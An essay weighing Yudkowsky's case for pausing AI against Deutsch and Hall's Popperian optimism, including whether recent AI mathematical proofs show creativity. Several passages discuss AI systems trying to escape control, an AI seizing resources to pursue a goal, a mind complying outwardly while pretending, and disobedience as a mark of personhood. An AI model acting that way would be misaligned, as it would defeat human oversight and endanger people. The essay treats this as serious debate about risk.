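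Developers can test weaker systems first and fix what goes wrong. Yudkowsky replies that a system too weak to overpower people may behave well because it has no alternative. He thinks the first system able to overpower people will be the first real test, and that methods developed on weaker systems are likely to fail it. A critic can answer that capability grows by degrees, so systems will make many serious but survivable attempts to escape control before any could succeed, and people will learn from those attempts. The two sides therefore disagree about how far lessons from systems people can correct apply to systems they can't.

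Popper said that the advantage of criticism is that our theories can die in our place. A bridge designer, for example, can find a fault on paper before anyone is hurt. Yudkowsky likewise wants people to refute bad designs for superintelligence before anyone builds one, but he does not think anybody yet has a good enough theory to do so.

Some people who share Deutsch's enthusiasm for progress accept that there may be exceptions. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether a discovery is one often depends on what is developed first. Long-range missiles, for example, are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective shield. But he thinks there may be some recipes that no defence can match, and that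 the only protection would be not to develop the science that leads to them. Nielsen doubts that a perfectly obedient superintelligence would solve the problem, since a doomsday cult could give it orders. He believes people will one day find such recipes, but admits that this belief rests partly on a physicist's intuition. *We're not ready* starts from the presumption that progress is good and worries are overblown, but treats AI as a big exception. It discloses the writer's financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage to Anthropic's president.

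An advocate of a pause can argue from Hall's own rule that nobody may destroy the means of error correction. People are the only known beings who create explanations, so killing them all would destroy those means. If building superintelligence by present methods might do that, and a pause would make it less likely, then the rule favours a pause. The rule's phrase "at all costs" also makes it hard for Hall to reply that a pause would be too expensive.

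To reject the argument, Hall has to deny either that such a system might kill everyone or that a pause would help. He could deny the first by arguing that present methods will never produce a mind capable of it. Or he could argue, as his admirer does, that a mind that understood the world better than we do would also have better morals and would see why murder is wrong. That second argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of his philosophy. Deutsch and Hall hold that every thinker makes mistakes, including moral ones, and a new and very powerful mind might correct its mistake about murder too late to save anyone.

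Hall can object more easily to a warning that something "might" lead to disaster, because almost any act might do so in some story. Physicists don't cancel an experiment because somebody warns that it will anger a god. Hall can say that a bad explanation is no reason to do anything, and that Yudkowsky's explanation is bad. That position is consistent, but the charge of pessimism adds nothing to it, because heeding a good explanation is ordinary prudence and a bad one can be rejected for being bad.

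### Six months or indefinitely

Hall may do better to argue that a pause wouldn't help, though the strength of that argument depends on the pause's length. Popper recommended that reformers take small steps whose results they can inspect and, if necessary, reverse. A six-month pause is such a step, because other research continues, the end date is fixed, and the labs can resume training if the pause turns out to be a mistake. One drawback is that companies keep accumulating chips in the meantime and may then make a sudden jump in capability, a problem known as compute overhang.

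An indefinite worldwide ban is much harder to reconcile with Popper's advice. States would have to keep up the chip tracking and the threat of force that Yudkowsky proposed for decades. If the ban were a mistake, the institutions that enforced it would have an interest in not finding out. Some campaigners do want such a ban. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore defines a pause as indefinite and global. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also raises the concern that a society may drift from a short pause into a permanent ban that nobody explicitly chose. Still, later governments can repeal a treaty, while extinction is irreversible. A short pause fits Hall's rule most easily, which is a difficulty for Yudkowsky because he never thought six months would save anyone.

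### What became of the calls

The labs did not pause. At the end of May 2023, the heads of the leading labs joined about 350 people in signing a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it committed them to nothing. In July, Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company. People have survived more than three years of training without a pause. This shows that the systems built so far were not lethal, but Yudkowsky never claimed that ChatGPT was, and it doesn't show what a much more capable system would do. It counts more against the view that the six-month pause itself was urgent.

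In June 2026 the United States government banned Anthropic's Fable model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*, Shapira called the official reasons boneheaded but welcomed the ban as proof that a government can pause AI. The ban covered only one model, so it proved this only on a small scale.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the government to support international tools for slowing AI down, according to a summary of The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They wanted to establish a means of coordination first, more than they wanted an immediate halt. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December.

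It is hard to call these people enemies of progress. Their proposal weakens the idea that only pessimists want limits, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is right about extinction. The proposal also fits the argument about incentives, since the leading companies would write the rules that their rivals had to follow. Agreed limits could work as a compromise between the two philosophies if labs raised them in small steps and learned from each step before taking the next.

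But any such limit needs a measure of capability. If the measure missed part of what makes a model capable, a lab could stay under the limit while its models kept getting more powerful.

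## Can AI of the present kind become the mind that Yudkowsky fears?

Hall's confidence about AI rests on Deutsch's view that a person is a universal explainer, a being that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. When Hall and Ravikant interviewed Deutsch for Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, Hall named this as the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* that had excited him most. Hall and Deutsch think large language models will not become universal explainers by growing larger, and that a machine that did become one would be a person, no more beyond our understanding than another human.

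### The argument from universality

An explanation, in Deutsch's sense, is an account of what exists and how and why it behaves as it does, and a good one is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, has no details that can be swapped like this, and it also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

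Deutsch agrees with Popper that explanations begin as guesses. He gave Naval the example of Darwin, who took the existing words "natural" and "selection" and gave them a meaning that made it possible to state the solution to an ancient problem in a paragraph. Deutsch said that *On the Origin of Species* is among all possible books, but that nobody could find it by searching them. Even a single page of 2,000 characters, drawn from a set of 30, could be filled in 30^2000, or about 10^2954, ways, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

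Deutsch agreed that ChatGPT could mix existing ideas and produce things he had not expected, but he counted neither as creativity. He compared it with students who do so many practice tests that they get a feel for the questions without learning any mathematics. On this view, more computing power would improve the mixtures without producing understanding. To build an AGI, somebody would first have to discover how people create explanations.

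Hall ties creativity to disobedience. He told Deutsch that a physicist who improves on general relativity has to reject some part of it. In his view, if OpenAI's programmers made a chatbot that refused to chat, it might be an AGI, but they would throw it away as a failed program. Some researchers hope that a chatbot in a robot body would learn from the world as a baby does. Hall responded, "who prompts it?", since something has to decide which data matter.

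The argument is weakest where it describes language models. Deutsch also mentioned monkeys at typewriters, and the impossibility of searching all books counts against them because they hit keys at random. A language model never searches that whole space, because training makes some continuations enormously more probable than others. The universality of human minds doesn't settle whether a model can reach a new explanation this way. As part of his evidence, Deutsch described asking for a picture of Socrates among his friends, with the young Plato built like a wrestler. The software drew Plato bare-chested, and Deutsch could not get it to dress him again. He had used only versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT, so the failure is weak evidence about later models.

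### Speed and superintelligence

Deutsch also told Naval that there is no such thing as superintelligence. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He thinks people's ability to explain things rests on the same universality, so they could in principle understand anything a supposed superintelligence understood.

This conclusion is about what a mind can eventually understand, and it sets no limit on how fast a mind can think. Deutsch treats differences in memory and efficiency among humans as inessential, a matter of "a factor of two or five". A computer's advantage could be much larger. A program that thought exactly like a good physicist, but 1,000 times as fast, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. People could follow every one of its explanations and still be too slow to compete with it. Yudkowsky's argument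 requires only a mind that carries out a plan before people have understood it, even if they could understand it eventually.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same interview, Deutsch made the kind of risky prediction that Popper recommended. He said of language models, "If they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong," and he expected that they would not prove it "or anything like it".

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, it is the sum

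ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Riemann guessed that, leaving aside the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. AI had already proved that the zeros lie no more than 3/8 from that line, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title makes fun of an old term for language models as mindless repeaters of text.

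On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full conjecture. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had verified it. Neither Deutsch nor Hall is known to have responded to the proof.

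Deutsch's forecast has failed, unless "they" means a model working alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the collaboration took months and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Deutsch's comparison still looks wrong however people divide the credit, because a student who had only got used to the look of test papers would not make a crucial suggestion in a proof like this one.

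It is less clear whether the proof contains a new explanation. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Nobody knows yet whether this proof has either. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

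De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given nobody any insight. Deutsch would recognise their distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing why. But their complaint is about what readers have learned so far, and an idea in the 17 million lines would be new even if nobody had found it yet. Mathematicians may find one in the coming months, or they may find a huge number of routine cases. They are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which could show what a human explanation of the same fact looks like.

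### Search within known ideas

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 fits the recombination view better. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can under a smooth outside force, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* If every agent ran throughout, that was about a century of machine work. But Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used. OpenAI also chose the problem. According to Smithsonian magazine, the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The agents were therefore applying an approach that people had developed to a problem that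 people had chosen, although most human mathematicians do the same.

A result from 2 December is harder to attribute to brute search. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis onto itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space that can have infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that the company's researchers confirmed it.

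De Toffoli and Duede's complaint has little force here, because people can read five pages. Marcus's point about months of human guidance has little force here either. The model produced a construction that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and it held up when checked. That is at least close to what Popper meant by a conjecture, though it answered a question that people had asked.

Noam Brown of OpenAI drew a similar line earlier in the year, when he said that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?* also credits frontier models with great skill at modifying known concepts, and treats the creation of new ones as a separate kind of intelligence. One earlier episode is relevant to Hall's question about prompting. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis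 but found a different result along the way and volunteered to write it up as a paper. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and the result came from work on an assigned problem rather than one Claude had freely chosen.

Evidence from AI research points in both directions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. For a Popperian, choosing experiments well is part of criticism, but the researchers supplied the tasks.

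In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Deutsch had told Naval that existing systems cannot use a failed conjecture to make a better one, and the reliance on first attempts looks like a milder form of that fault.

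The findings are compatible if the models are good at guessing and poor at criticising their own guesses. A proof checker rejects a bad step, and an experiment can contradict a bad hypothesis, so in mathematics and in TasteVal much of the criticism came from outside the model. In Epoch AI's research tasks, the models had to judge for themselves what was good. This supports Hall's argument that something is missing, but it also suggests that a model may not need the missing part where it can get quick and reliable corrections from outside.

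### What would change Deutsch's mind

Agreeing beforehand on what counts as a new explanation would help, but Deutsch told Naval that nobody can define creativity, knowledge or explanation. He argued that anyone who had a definition could build a formal system to meet it, and that the definition would then confine the system. For example, a machine limited to the axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem.

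The example is weaker than it sounds. Arithmetic can prove a coded version of the theorem, which says that if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they cannot prove a particular statement. But it cannot prove that the axioms are consistent. Deutsch also believes that an AGI is possible. An AGI would be a program, so on his view some program must be able to create explanations. His argument doesn't show that a language model could never be such a program.

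Without a definition of creativity, someone who denies that AI is creative can reclassify each new success as uncreative. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who, less than a week after the Riemann proof, said that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge is only partly fair to Deutsch and Hall, who had stressed the choice of problems well before the proof. Deutsch can also, without defining creativity, name an achievement that would convince him, as he did with the Riemann hypothesis.

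Deutsch accepted another such test on 24 September 2025. Sam Altman was being interviewed on stage in Berlin when the host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that GPT-8 had "figured out quantum gravity", the theory that would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and could tell the story of how it had done so, including why it had decided to work on that problem. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* and The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* report in paraphrase that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing. His reason, according to The Decoder, was that people show they are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

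This test is stricter than the remark about Riemann. The Riemann proof would fail it because Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days. AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity in November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), but that is not yet a solution, and people still set the agenda. The request for a story is also flawed, because a language model can write a convincing account of its motives whether or not the account is true. A tester would also need records of what the system did before anyone asked.

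### Would a cleverer mind be a better one?

Hall's admirer argues from history that a cleverer mind would have better morals. People came to accept equality and liberty because they found better explanations than the ones that had justified slavery and tyranny, and the admirer expects a mind with still better explanations to go further. The admirer also thinks a real AGI should have the rights of a person, and that locking it up would be the surest way to make an enemy of it.

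Deutsch was more guarded. He told Naval he could not take AGIs seriously as a threat to civilisation, but said only that "it's to be hoped" that the first ones will belong to the culture of the Enlightenment.

Yudkowsky answers that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is often called the orthogonality thesis. A system could understand exactly why people condemn murder and have no wish to avoid it, much as an atheist can understand a religion. As an example, he told Patel that his parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he learned to comply and pretend. Patel pointed out that most children do keep the religion they grow up with. Yudkowsky replied that today's religions are the ones people tend to keep, and that one brought by aliens would lose many more people. When Patel suggested that breeders could produce very clever and very kind people, Yudkowsky said the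 breeders would be starting with minds that already had much of what they wanted.

Deutsch's remark about choosing motivations suggests a better reply. A universal explainer can criticise its goals as well as its theories. A machine that pursued one goal for ever, whatever it learned, would have a subject it could not think about, and so would not be universal. This is a good objection to the idea that any goal could stay fixed in a mind of any power. But a machine that can't question its goals may still keep a bad one, and the objection doesn't show that a mind that can question its goals would change them for the better. Disobedience, which Hall treats as a mark of personhood, includes disobeying whoever taught the machine that murder is wrong.

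### Danger without understanding

Even if scaling never produces a universal explainer, it may produce something dangerous. The smallpox virus cannot explain anything, yet it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. People eradicated it because only they could create explanations, which supports Deutsch's view, but the knowledge came too late for those victims. A system that only recombined known ideas would have no morals to improve, and it might still combine known biology and engineering into a weapon.

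Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains such a scenario. In Williams's retelling, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the proof. This AI needs great skill at planning and engineering, but it doesn't need to choose its own problems. Claude helped find the real proof without doing anything like this, so a system can be very good at a task without pursuing it at any cost. Yudkowsky nonetheless took the proof as a warning about capability. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium.

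Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's results give this some support. If it is true, people would keep an important advantage in any conflict, because they could invent a defence the machine could not anticipate. Hall's argument is most reassuring about machines that would need new explanations to defeat humanity or to design much better successors. It is less reassuring about a machine that could win with existing ideas, because people would have to notice the attack and then have time to invent a defence.
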